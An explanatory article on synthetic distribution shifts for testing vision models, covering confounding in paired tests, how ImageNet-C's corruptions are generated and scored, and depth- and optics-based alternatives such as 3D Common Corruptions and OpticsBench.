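# Synthetic distribution shifts for testing vision models: image corruptions, 3D rendering and the limits of their realism

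## What is a synthetic distribution shift, and what is it a substitute for?

A synthetic distribution shift is a change that researchers make by computer to a vision model's test images to learn how the model performs under conditions missing from its ordinary test images. They may add noise or artificial fog to existing photographs, render a 3D object from unusual angles, or have an image generator produce a scene from a written description. Each method is a substitute for collecting real photographs of the same kinds of objects under the changed conditions, which is slower and more expensive.

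Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that name what an image shows. Developers train a classifier on labelled photographs, then measure its accuracy, the share of correct answers, on a test set of other photographs from the same source. The usual source is ImageNet, a collection of web photographs with 1,000 classes and a test set of 50,000 images. High accuracy on this test set is good evidence that a classifier will do well on similar photographs, but rather weak evidence that it will do well on photographs from elsewhere. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had people photograph household objects at home, in randomly chosen rooms and orientations. Classifiers trained on ImageNet did 40 to 45% worse on these pictures than on other benchmarks.

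### Distribution shift and covariate shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model trained on and the data it receives later. For example, a developer might train a dog classifier on photographs taken in gardens, parks and living rooms, then want to use it on photographs taken at a beach. The dogs and the meaning of "dog" are the same, but the background is now sand and surf instead of grass.

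This is a covariate shift: the images change, and the correct label given the image does not. With x for an image and y for its correct label, *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) puts it as follows:

P_train(x, y) = P_train(x) · P(y | x)

P_test(x, y) = P_test(x) · P(y | x)

The two lines differ in the chance of drawing a given image, but the rule that links images to labels, P(y | x), is the same in both. The thesis *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) also describes two other kinds of change. In a label shift, the mix of classes changes (more cats, fewer dogs). In a concept shift, the rule itself changes, as it would if "dog" came to include wolves.

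A model can fail even when the rule still holds because, according to the thesis, the rule may be stable for only some features of the image. For example, the shape of a muzzle goes with "dog" everywhere, but grass does so only in the training photographs. Both predicted the label during training, so training did not penalise a model for relying on the grass.

Corruptions and renderings are meant to simulate covariate shift, which limits how far a tester can distort an image. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) requires that the distortion preserve the image's meaning. If fog is thick enough to hide a dog, the image no longer has a correct label and can't be used to test the model.

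*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift natural if the dataset uses only unmodified images, and synthetic if it comes from modifying existing images to test robustness. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) also counts images a computer generates from scratch as synthetic, which is the more useful definition.

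Synthetic shifts also differ in where the change enters the making of an image. In *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) describe a chain that runs from the object and its environment, through the sensor, to a last processing step such as JPEG compression. A robustness test changes one link and leaves the earlier ones alone. For example, snow changes the environment, and lens distortion changes the sensor. They reserve "distribution shift" for a true change in the source of images, such as moving a street-sign classifier to another country, and treat snow or blur as rare draws from the original source. Taori and colleagues use the term for both. The looser usage does little harm if readers remember that a large drop in performance under a rare condition may affect the user very little on average.

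### The ideal test is a set of pairs

To learn what the beach does to the dog classifier, one would want two photographs of every dog, in the same posture and light and from the same distance, one on grass and one on sand. The beach picture is then a counterfactual image, one that matches the original data except for a single specified change. Let correct(x) be 1 if the model labels image x correctly and 0 if it does not. Over n pairs, each with an original x and its counterfactual x′, the quantity wanted is

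mean drop = (1/n) · Σ [correct(x) − correct(x′)]

Say there are 100 dogs, each pictured once on grass and once on a beach. The model is right on both pictures for 78 of them, right only on grass for 12, right only on the beach for 3 and wrong on both for 7. The mean drop in accuracy is (12 − 3)/100, or 9 points, which is also the difference between the overall accuracies of 90% on grass and 81% on the beach. Pairing the pictures therefore doesn't change the mean drop, but it ensures that only the background differs between the two sets.

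Without that assurance the figure can go badly wrong. Suppose that beach photographs also tend to show the dog from further away, and that the model's true accuracies (invented here for illustration) are these:

| | Dog close to the camera | Dog far away |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 90% | 60% |
| Beach | 85% | 55% |

The beach background lowers accuracy by 5 points whether the dog is close or distant. Suppose the dog is distant in 10% of the grass photographs and 80% of the beach photographs. Accuracy is then 87% on the grass set and 61% on the beach set. The tester reports a drop of 26 points, but 21 of those points come from distance. Distance is a confounding shift here, an unintended change that accompanies the intended one and can explain the result. A confounding shift can also hide part of the intended shift's effect. If the beach photographs were all close-ups, the measured drop would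 be only 2 points, which understates the effect of the beach.

In face analysis, for example, one study measured how often commercial systems misjudged gender in portraits of members of parliament from Scandinavia and Africa, and found far more errors on dark-skinned women than on any other group. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) noticed that almost no light-skinned woman in those portraits has short hair, so hair length varies with skin tone. Two classifiers of their own repeated the earlier error pattern on the portraits. They also ran both classifiers on generated sets of eight matched faces that differ in skin tone, hair length and gender. On these faces, skin tone had no consistent effect, while shorter hair raised the error rate for women.

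Balakrishnan and colleagues equate the mean change with what statisticians call the average treatment effect. They point out that found photographs can never measure it exactly, because nobody has a photograph of the same person with both skin tones. They tested two research classifiers using one face generator, so their result doesn't settle what was wrong with the commercial systems, but it does show that an uncontrolled test can lead engineers to choose the wrong remedy. The generator also introduced confounds. At first, shortening the hair made the faces look more masculine. The researchers corrected for this and paid people to annotate every image, but they still suspected that earrings had an effect they hadn't measured.

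### Three ways to get the images

The most direct way is to take the photographs. For ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues recruited 5,982 people online, whose phones showed them how to turn each object and where to stand. The team assigned background, viewpoint and rotation at random instead of making pairs. Random assignment also breaks the link between object and setting, provided that people comply. Many did not, and the team discarded about 48% of the 95,824 pictures, often because the worker had photographed a screen instead of an object. At the reported minute and a half per object and ten dollars an hour, wages came to about 48 cents for each picture kept.

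The harder limit is which objects can be photographed at all. The team started with a list of 420 household objects and removed 55 classes because they were fixed in place, unsafe, private, confusing or alive. They removed another 52, including golf clubs, because too few people owned one. Tighter control over the photographs narrows the range further. *What can we learn about CNNs from a large scale controlled object* (2015) describes photographing toy models from 16 categories on a turntable, with 8 rotations, 11 cameras, 5 lighting conditions and 3 focus settings. This produces 1,320 pictures of each object on each background, and more than 20 million in total.

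Searching the web is far cheaper. It works reasonably well for a dog on a beach, at least in that such pictures exist. But people upload the pictures they like, and *OOWL500* (2021) observes that this makes the conditions a tester wants, poor lighting, odd viewpoints and motion blur, hard to find in quantity. Vendrow and colleagues report that searches for many uncommon combinations return images that lack either the object or the requested change. When they searched for plates with utensils, nearly all the plates in the results were empty, while plates in ImageNet usually hold food.

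Some confounds in web images are not visible in the picture. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) examines models trained to classify images by which of several web collections they came from. The models assigned the great majority of meaningless computer-made textures of 100 × 100 pixels to DataComp, a collection in which that size is common. They assigned most textures of 640 × 640 pixels to CC, where that size is typical. A tester who compares two sets of downloaded photographs may therefore be measuring the effect of image size.

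Synthesis gives the tester the most control. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) shows the same 3D object upright and rotated, without a background, so that any difference in performance "can only be caused by rotation". The tester can also choose any combination of setting, time of day and weather. Once the materials exist, making another image takes little more than computing time, but checking it may cost more. Balakrishnan and colleagues paid 1.2 cents for each of about 520,000 human judgements on 13,000 generated faces, or about 48 cents an image.

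### The two complaints

Vendrow and colleagues list two older forms of synthesis: processing existing photographs, as in the corruption benchmark ImageNet-C, and rendering scenes in a 3D simulator, as in the testing framework 3DB. They object that such methods "often produce images that are not photorealistic", or else need laborious preparation such as a 3D scan of the object. They make this objection in passing while proposing an image generator as the alternative, so one shouldn't treat it as a measured result. But the value of these tests does depend mostly on how realistic the images are and how much work they take to prepare.

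Lack of photorealism amounts to a confounding shift, but how much it matters depends on the comparison. If both images in a pair are renderings, a constant loss of accuracy cancels. Suppose that rendering lowers the dog classifier's accuracy by 20 points everywhere. Close-up accuracy then falls from 90% to 70% on grass and from 85% to 65% on the beach, and the difference between the two backgrounds is still 5 points. An uneven loss does not cancel. If rendered fur looks so unlike real fur that the classifier depends more heavily on the background, accuracy might be 70% on grass and 40% on the beach, and the 30-point difference would be a poor guide to the effect of background in photographs. The problem is worse for corruptions, because the original is a photograph and only its partner has been altered by computer, so whatever is artificial about the simulated fog counts in full as an effect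 of fog.

Rendering an object requires a 3D model of it, which limits the objects a test can include but doesn't undermine the comparison for any one object. If most of the available 3D models are of furniture, the average drop in performance mostly reflects furniture. An image generator that works from a text prompt needs no 3D model, but it gives the tester less control over what else in the picture changes.

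### Four claims that need different evidence

Suppose the dog classifier loses 12 points on rendered beaches. One might conclude that it is worse than a rival that loses 6 (a claim about ranking), that it will lose about 12 points on real beaches (the size of the drop), that it has a weakness with beaches (the existence of a failure), or that sand is the cause (the cause of the failure). A test can be good evidence for one of these claims and poor evidence for another.

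Checking whether a synthetic test ranks models as real photographs do requires scores for many models on both, and a choice between ranking by accuracy on the shifted images and ranking by accuracy lost. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted images but loses 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. The evidence on whether the synthetic and real rankings agree is conflicting. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares models that label every part of a street scene, and finds a very strong correlation between their mean scores on artificial corruptions and their scores on ACDC, a set of real street scenes in bad weather and at night. It concludes that there is no need to collect such images. That seems to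 me too strong a conclusion to draw from a correlation, since generally better models could score higher on both tests even if the corruptions measured nothing specific to weather.

After subtracting the accuracy expected from a model's score on the ordinary test set, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic shifts is at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones.

Matching the size of the drop is a stricter requirement, because the synthetic and real tests must agree in points lost. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, scored these kinds of agreement separately on medical images. They trained a generative model to alter an X-ray as though a different scanner had taken it. They then compared the resulting change in classifier performance with the change on real images from that scanner,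 matched for diagnosis and age group. On chest X-rays, the synthetic test got the direction of the change right for every combination of model and scanner. The correlation between synthetic and real changes was 0.93, but Kendall's τ, which measures agreement in order and reaches 1 when two orders are identical, was only 0.49. Performance fell on one scanner and rose on the other, which probably explains much of the high correlation.

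On mammograms, the synthetic test predicted the direction of the change in score correctly in 96% of combinations, but it underestimated the size of the change for some scanners. For one of them, the Senograph 2000D, its estimate was off by 0.031 on average (on a scale where a perfect classifier scores 1), hardly better than the 0.033 from a plain brightness-curve adjustment. The generative model was also trained on images from the target scanners, so the method needs some real data from a new condition before it can imitate that condition.

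It is much easier to show that a failure exists, because a few real photographs can confirm a weakness found in a synthetic test. Vendrow and colleagues, for example, photographed real plates to check a weakness that their generated plates had suggested. Synthetic tests cannot rule out failures, however, since a model that passes every test on rendered beaches may still fail on a real beach because of something the renderer left out.

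Claims about cause need the controlled pairs and a check that nothing else changed. For these claims, an unrealistic image can be better evidence than a photograph from the web, which is why the study of unusual poses uses bare rotated objects. The paper describes these stimuli as not entirely realistic. They isolate the effect of rotation on pictures of that kind, but only tests on photographs of real objects can show whether the effect is the same size there.

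## How are image corruptions made and scored?

A corruption is a fixed operation, such as adding noise or blur, that a program applies to a photograph at a set severity. The best-known test of this kind is ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 operations, each at five severities, to the ordinary ImageNet test photographs, which gives 75 altered copies of the test set. In the version provided by TensorFlow, a machine learning library, each copy has 50,000 images, so the whole test has 3.75 million.

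| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise; shot noise, from the random arrival of light; impulse noise, which pushes scattered pixels to extreme values |
| Blur | defocus; frosted glass; motion; zoom, as when a camera rushes towards an object |
| Weather | snow; frost on a lens or window; fog; brightness |
| Digital | contrast; elastic distortion, which stretches or squeezes small regions; pixelation; JPEG compression |

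Each corrupted image has a matching original photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supply four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning models, since tuning on the 15 test corruptions would inflate the score.

### Four operations, pixel by pixel

The settings below come from YAMLE, a machine-learning toolkit that includes an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code. Its developers rewrote the motion blur but changed the other three operations described here only to allow other image sizes.

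Gaussian noise is the simplest corruption. The program adds a separate random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero to each pixel's red, green and blue values, which range from 0 to 1. It then sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. The five severity levels use standard deviations of 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38. At the highest level, almost a fifth of the values in a mid-grey area end up at 0 or 1.

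Hendrycks and Dietterich note that Gaussian noise can appear in low light. Photographs taken in dim rooms are usually dark as well as noisy, but this corruption doesn't darken the image. It also draws each pixel's noise independently from the same distribution. In a camera, the noise depends on how much light reached each pixel (the shot-noise corruption imitates this), and the camera's processing tends to spread the noise across neighbouring pixels.

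Motion blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels along a short straight line through it. The program picks the line's angle at random from a 90-degree range and uses it for the whole image. In YAMLE's version, the line is 21 pixels long at severity 1 and 41 at severity 5. The weights decrease from the centre along a bell curve, whose standard deviation grows from 3 pixels to 15. Because the averaging is the same everywhere, the result resembles a picture of a flat poster taken with a moving camera. On a real street, a passing car blurs while the parked cars behind it stay sharp, and a camera that moves sideways blurs near objects more than distant ones. The operation can't reproduce either effect because the photograph doesn't record what moved or how far away it was.

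Fog starts from a random cloud texture. To make one, the program fills in a grid from coarse to fine, setting each new point to the average of its neighbours plus a random amount that shrinks at every finer scale. Write x for the original value of a pixel, F for the texture at that point (between 0 and 1), m for the brightest value in the photograph and k for the strength of the fog. The new value is

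x′ = (x + k·F) · m / (m + k)

The strength k rises from 1.5 at severity 1 to 3 at severity 5. With m = 1 and F = 0.5, a dark pixel at 0.2 and a light neighbour at 0.8 become 0.38 and 0.62 at severity 1, and about 0.43 and 0.58 at severity 5. The gap between them shrinks from 0.6 to 0.24 and then to 0.15. Real fog has much the same effect on distant objects but far less on near ones. The formula has no term for distance, so a dog a metre from the camera fades as much as the hills behind it. Later methods try to correct this by estimating depth.

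The program applies real JPEG compression by saving the image as a JPEG file and opening it again. The format divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns and rounds off the strength of each pattern, most coarsely for fine detail. A quality setting controls the rounding. The five severities use settings of 25, 18, 15, 10 and 7, far lower than those used for ordinary photographs. An image shared online may have been resized and compressed several times by different programs, but the test adds only one round of compression.

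How faithfully an operation can reproduce a real effect depends largely on when that effect occurs in the making of an image. Compression is applied to a finished photograph, so a program that edits pixels can reproduce it. Fog lies between the object and the camera, and its effect depends on distances that the photograph doesn't record.

### From error rates to a single score

The basic measurement is the error rate, the share of images on which the classifier's first answer is wrong. The hardest corruptions would dominate a plain average of error rates, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012 that serves as a fixed yardstick. Write E(f, c, s) for the error rate of classifier f on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

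CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s)

with both sums running over the five severities. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions. Researchers usually give it as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

The relative version first subtracts each classifier's error on clean photographs:

Relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, c, s) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, c, s) − E(AlexNet, clean)]

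Relative corruption error measures how much a corruption adds to a classifier's error, compared with how much it adds to AlexNet's. The relative mean corruption error (relative mCE) is the average of this measure over 15 corruptions.

ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, versions of a widely used network with 18 and 50 layers, rank in opposite orders on the two scores. The table shows their results on pixelated images, with their error rates calculated from the published scores.

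| | Error on clean images | Mean error on pixelated images | Corruption error | Rise in error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 71.8% | 100 | 28.3 points | 100 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 57.6% | 80 | 27.4 points | 97 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 55.3% | 77 | 31.4 points | 111 |

ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than ResNet-18 on pixelated images, so its corruption error is better. But it starts from a lower error on clean photographs and loses more accuracy when images are pixelated, so its relative score is worse. Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 also has a better mCE (76.7 against 84.7) but a slightly worse relative mCE (105.0 against 103.9).

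ResNet-50 is the better choice of the two for a pixelated camera feed. The relative score tests whether classifiers that improve on clean photographs also lose less accuracy when images are corrupted. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from it that robustness "in itself has barely changed" between AlexNet and ResNet. That conclusion relies on a measure that favors weak classifiers, because they have less accuracy to lose. A classifier that guesses at random among 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time with or without noise, so its relative score is 0, better than that of any real model. AlexNet already misclassifies 88.6% of images with Gaussian noise, so its accuracy could not fall much further.

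Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives the corruptions different weights, which nobody chose. AlexNet's error rises by 13 points under brightness changes and by 48.8 under impulse noise, so one extra point of error adds 7.7 to a model's relative score for brightness but only about 2 for impulse noise. SqueezeNet, a small network, has a relative error of 229 on JPEG compression, which alone accounts for nearly half of the amount by which its relative mCE exceeds AlexNet's.

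Hendrycks and Dietterich also made a companion test, ImageNet-P, to measure how erratic a classifier is, which an error rate doesn't capture. It consists of short sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame, and they count how often the classifier's answer changes. On sequences that gradually change the photograph's scale, ResNet-18 changes its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

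### Detection, segmentation and driving

The same 15 corruptions can also test detectors, which draw boxes around objects, and segmentation models, which label every pixel. Most of them leave the correct boxes and outlines unchanged, though elastic distortion is an exception because it moves the pixels. The original code expected images of one fixed size. Michaelis and colleagues, who studied object detection for driving in winter, extended it to images of any size and shape. Their package is available on PyPI, the public Python package index.

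*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) reports results for 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors on the 15 corruptions. The test images include street scenes from the driving dataset Cityscapes. It does not use AlexNet as a baseline, and its main measure is a model's lowest score across the corruptions at a given severity. For segmentation, the score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions. By this measure, segmentation models whose image-processing core is a transformer, a newer type of network, did significantly better than those with an older convolutional core.

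A worst-case score makes sense for a car, since a system that works in 14 conditions and fails in the fifteenth isn't safe. But the result then depends heavily on how harsh the designers made the worst corruption. Using worst-case scores instead of averages seems to have mattered little here, because both led to the same findings.

### Severity and frequency

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose the severity settings by judgement and describe the results as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing". The level numbers don't measure any common quantity. For example, fog has the same strength at severities 3 and 4 and differs only in texture. In YAMLE, the highest noise setting for pictures 64 pixels wide is 0.18, which is the setting for severity 3 on full-size pictures. Drenkow and Unberath (2023), in *RobustCLEVR*, object that designers often set such levels without controlling for how much each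 one degrades the image. They also object to treating all levels as equally likely. Real severity varies continuously, as motion blur does with camera speed, and mild cases may be much more common than severe ones.

The frequency of each corruption is a larger gap, and one that the original definition leaves room for. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a classifier's expected accuracy over a set of corruptions C:

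𝔼_{c∼C} [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

Here the chance of drawing corruption c is meant to approximate how often it occurs in the world. The mCE instead weights 15 corruptions equally, which is understandable because their true frequencies are unknown and would differ between a phone, a car and a hospital scanner. But equal weighting can determine which model scores better. ResNet-18 has a lower, and therefore better, mCE than the older VGG-19, 84.7 to 88.9, and about a third of its lead comes from pixelation. VGG-19 is slightly ahead on fog, by 3 points, and on brightness, by 1 point, so the mCE ranks the slightly worse model higher for a roadside camera whose main problems are fog and changing daylight.

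In their 2021 review, Drenkow and colleagues found that researchers connected their corruptions to real conditions loosely, if at all. Of the 53 studies they counted on robustness to corruptions of this kind, 38 tested classifiers, four tested detectors and two tested segmentation models. Twenty-five studies covered only sensor faults such as noise and blur, nine covered only weather, lighting and other features of the environment, and seven covered only processing such as compression. Another 13 used a combination. Sensor faults were probably the most studied partly because noise is about the easiest thing to add to an image.

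Noise was also the most harmful corruption in 20 of the 31 studies that covered several kinds. In 11 studies, accuracy fell by more than 20% on noisy images even with the researchers' proposed remedy. It is hard to judge how much this matters without knowing how often cameras produce that much noise.

*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes an argument that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications, because it allows a model no prior knowledge of a corruption even when the model encounters the same one repeatedly. For example, a camera in all-day fog takes thousands of foggy pictures, which gives a system the chance to adjust, but ImageNet-C scores each picture as though it were the first.

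### Modelling how corruptions arise together

ImageNet-C applies its corruptions one at a time, apart from a light JPEG compression that all its files share. In the world they come in combinations with common causes. On a dark street a camera keeps its shutter open for longer, which blurs anything that moves, or raises its sensitivity, which increases the noise. Drenkow and Unberath therefore propose that testers write down a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Each corruption i has a severity γᵢ, which the program computes from the severities of its causes and a random term εᵢ:

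γᵢ = fᵢ(γ of the causes of i, εᵢ)

The program then applies the corruptions in the order set by the graph. If the tester draws no arrows between corruptions and makes all severities equally likely, the scheme is roughly the same as the usual test.

Drenkow and Unberath tested six models that learn to separate the objects in a picture without labels, using 10,000 rendered scenes of simple objects for each test. The corruptions were independent in some tests and formed a chain in others, starting with clouds and blur, followed by gamma (a change in the brightness curve) and then noise. The score measured the overlap between the objects a model found and the true objects, with a maximum of 100. Under gamma alone, with mild severities more common than strong ones, GNM scored 52 and SPAIR scored 31. At the gamma step of the chain, SPAIR scored higher than GNM, 59 to 56.

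So the assumptions behind a test can determine which model looks more robust. But the links between corruptions may not have caused the reversal. SPAIR scored far higher on images with clouds, blur and gamma together than on images with gamma alone, probably because the chain produced milder gamma changes. The spread of severities alone also matters a good deal. Under independent motion blur, SPAIR scored 47 with one spread and 31 with the other.

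Drenkow and Unberath do not claim that their graphs match the causes at work in real cameras, and they concede that adding corruptions late in the rendering process limits realism. A causal graph still depends on someone's judgement, but it makes that judgement explicit, so others can inspect and dispute it. It seems most useful for a particular product. The maker of a delivery robot could use the times and places in its image records to estimate how often its camera operates in darkness or rain, much as Drenkow and colleagues suggest in their review. A general benchmark has no such records because it isn't tied to a particular camera.

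### The case for a fixed test

Hendrycks and Dietterich mainly wanted to stop researchers from choosing corruptions that make their own methods look good, and not knowing how often each corruption occurs in practice does little harm to that purpose. For example, when they cleaned images with a denoising filter before classification, ResNet-50's mCE worsened from 76.7 to 82.1. They thought the filter had probably removed fine detail from images with other corruptions, which cancelled its gains on noise. A team that tested only on noisy images could have reported that the filter helped.

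ImageNet-C is also cheap to use, since it requires only a download and some computing time. At ObjectNet's 48 cents a picture, 3.75 million photographs would cost $1.8 million in wages.

The project gives everyone the same corrupted images. Its instructions, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, strongly recommend using these rather than generating new ones, so that results stay consistent. The project's leaderboard compares training methods on a single network, ResNet-50. The best entry lowers the mCE from 76.7 to 53.6, while the error on clean photographs rises from 23.85% to 24.2%. Such a large gain with almost no change in clean accuracy is good evidence that the training method made the network better at handling these corruptions, though it may not carry over to real fog.

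Comparing scores still requires care because baselines and software differ. Patch Uniform's mCE of 74.3 on the leaderboard is 2.4 points better than the standard ResNet-50's, but 6.3 points better than the 80.6 scored by the ResNet-50 its developers started from. Both YAMLE and the package on PyPI replace the original motion blur with a new version, so a laboratory that generates its images with either one is not running quite the same test.

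## Can photographs be altered more realistically?

ImageNet-C's fog and blur ignore distance because the program that adds them has only a flat picture. Later tests still alter photographs but supply some of the missing information, such as the distance to each surface, the way a lens spreads light, or the outline of the object.

*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) uses distances within a scene to alter photographs. Most of its 20 corruptions need only a photograph and its depth map, which gives the distance from the camera to the surface at every pixel.

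### Fog that depends on distance

Write J for the clean value of a pixel, A for the brightness of the fog itself and t for the share of the object's light that gets through to the camera. The standard optical model gives the foggy value I as

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−β·d)

Here d is the distance to the surface and β is the thickness of the fog. The first term is what remains of the object's own light, and the second is the light the fog adds.

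If β is 0.02 per metre, t is about 0.82 at 10 m and 0.14 at 100 m. The table shows how this fog, with A = 1, changes a dark pixel and a light one, and compares it with ImageNet-C's mildest fog at a point where the cloud texture has a middling value.

| | t | Dark pixel (0.2) | Light pixel (0.8) | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-based fog, 10 m | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Depth-based fog, 100 m | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.08 |
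| ImageNet-C fog, any distance | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.24 |

The ImageNet-C formula is a special case of the optical one. If the brightest value in the photograph is 1, it rearranges to x·t + F·(1 − t), where t = 1/(1 + k) and the cloud texture F replaces A. But t is the same across the whole image. It is 0.40 at severity 1 and 0.25 at severity 5, the values that the depth-based formula gives at 46 m and 69 m. In effect, ImageNet-C fogs each photograph as if everything in it were about that far away, which adds too much fog to a dog across the garden and too little to a pedestrian 100 m down the road.

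Fog can be physically consistent with a scene and still be unlikely to occur there. Kar and colleagues built their starter dataset from 16,000 images in Taskonomy, a collection of building interiors. Fog with β = 0.02 would barely be visible there, since a wall 5 m away would keep 90% of its contrast. For corruptions with a counterpart in ImageNet-C, including fog, they adjusted each severity until the images were, on average, as similar to the originals as ImageNet-C's are. They didn't use weather records to set the fog's thickness. Matching ImageNet-C makes the two tests easier to compare, but it carries over ImageNet-C's arbitrary severity levels.

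### Blur, lighting and occlusion

To simulate defocus, the program splits the scene into layers by distance and picks a part to keep sharp. It blurs each layer according to its distance from that part and then recombines the layers.

To simulate camera motion, the method turns the pixels into points in space, moves a virtual camera along a short path and combines the views along it. Near objects therefore blur more than distant ones. The moving camera also uncovers background that isn't in the photograph, so a separate program has to estimate what belongs there. Because only the camera moves, this corruption can't reproduce the blur of a passing car.

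Lighting changes and occlusion require more than a depth map. To add a flash or a shadow, the team places lamps in Blender, a 3D graphics program, and computes how they would light a mesh of the scene. To hide part of a fridge, the program searches for a camera position from which another object, such as a plant, blocks the view. This needs a scan of the room with every object labelled, so it is closer to rendering than to photo editing.

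Three corruptions use no 3D information. One of them, low-light noise, darkens the picture as well as adding noise, which corrects one fault of ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise.

### What the 3D corruptions exposed

Most of the experiments test models that estimate depth or surface normals (the direction each visible surface faces). Training a surface-normal model on ImageNet-C's corruptions reduced its error on those corruptions by 10%, from 6.43 to 5.78, but reduced its error on the 3D corruptions by only 3%, from 6.13 to 5.94. So most of the benefit of training on flat corruptions did not carry over to corruptions that take the scene's geometry into account.

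The team also tested classifiers on ImageNet photographs with estimated depth. The general trends matched those on ImageNet-C, with some exceptions. On ImageNet-C, a training method called ANT, which uses noise designed to fool the model, beats AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each training image. The two do about equally well on the 3D version. Adding another method, DeepAugment, to AugMix also helps much more on ImageNet-C than on the 3D version. One plausible reason is that developers had been measuring progress on ImageNet-C and kept whatever helped there. In May 2022 Kar and colleagues announced that the 3D version had become part of RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models.

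In the occlusion test, a segmentation model's outline of a fridge stayed about equally accurate until half the fridge was covered, while its outline of a couch got steadily worse as more of the couch was covered. Flat corruptions can't produce this kind of result, and averaging over objects would hide the difference.

### How well did the team check the realism?

Labelled photographs with real corruptions are scarce, so Kar and colleagues compared their defocus with that of Adobe After Effects, a commercial visual-effects program. They made 200 near-focused and far-focused images with each method and measured a surface-normal model's error on every image. The errors for the two methods had a correlation of 0.80. Errors under ordinary ImageNet-C defocus, and under shot noise as a control, correlated less strongly with the After Effects errors.

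This is decent evidence that the method needing less computation reproduces the one needing more. It is weaker evidence of realism, because no real lens was involved and the scenes came from Hypersim, a collection of computer-rendered interiors. The check also covers only near and far focus, so the evidence for the fog, motion blur and lighting is limited to the physics behind them and how they look.

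The training results have a similar gap. Adding 3D corruptions to the surface-normal model's training cut its error on the After Effects images from 6.50 to 4.94. On the ordinary photographs in OASIS, its error rose slightly, from 23.7 to 24.7 degrees. The team warns that OASIS scores can vary a lot, so the rise may mean little. Still, the only large gains they measured were on synthetic corruptions. For photographs with real blur, they show example predictions, which look better.

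Most photographs come without a depth map, so a model has to estimate one before fog can be added. Overestimating every distance by 20% is harmless, because the fog is still correct, just 20% thicker. Errors that vary within the picture do more damage. If the model places a dog's ear as far away as the hills behind it, the fog will obscure the ear as much as the hills.

The effect of a depth error also depends on the object's distance. With β = 0.02, overestimating an object's distance by 20% lowers t from 0.82 to 0.79 at 10 m, from 0.37 to 0.30 at 50 m and from 0.14 to 0.09 at 100 m. The change is largest at middle distances because there is little fog in front of near objects and far objects are already nearly invisible.

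Kar and colleagues tested the effect of using estimated depth on Replica, a set of scanned indoor spaces with known depth. They made 1,280 corrupted images using the true depth, then made them again using depth from MiDaS, an estimator that had not been trained on Replica. The tested model's errors on the two versions correlated at 0.79. This result is reassuring for indoor scenes, but it doesn't show how well the method works on streets or animals.

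### Simulating a lens

A real lens spreads the light from a distant point into a small patch, whose shape is called the point spread function. ImageNet-C simulates defocus with a uniform disk that is the same for every colour. *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2023) replaces the disk with patches computed from optical theory. Its test, OpticsBench, includes coma, which gives each point a comet-like tail, and astigmatism, which stretches each point.

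The calculation starts with the light wave as it leaves the lens. An imperfect lens makes some parts of the wave run ahead of others. The phase error φ at each point of the lens opening is a weighted sum of standard shapes Zᵢ, the Zernike polynomials, each of which corresponds to a type of aberration:

φ(x, y) = 2π · Σᵢ aᵢ Zᵢ(x, y)

The weights aᵢ set how much of each aberration the lens has. With P equal to 1 inside the opening and 0 outside, and ℱ for the Fourier transform, the point spread function is

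h = | ℱ{ P · exp(iφ) } |²

The program then spreads every pixel of the photograph into the patch h, separately for red, green and blue. Edges show coloured fringes where the three patches differ.

Müller and colleagues adjusted the weights until each patch removed about as much detail as ImageNet-C's disk at the same severity. Differences in accuracy should therefore come mainly from the shape and colour of the blur, not its amount. The ranking of 70 classifiers changed with the type of blur, and the team concludes that the disk is a weak proxy for real lens faults.

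A training experiment on 100 ImageNet classes also supports this. Training on the simulated patches raised the accuracy of ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50, by an average of 21.7 points on this test. The smallest gain was on the plain disk, which was not used in training.

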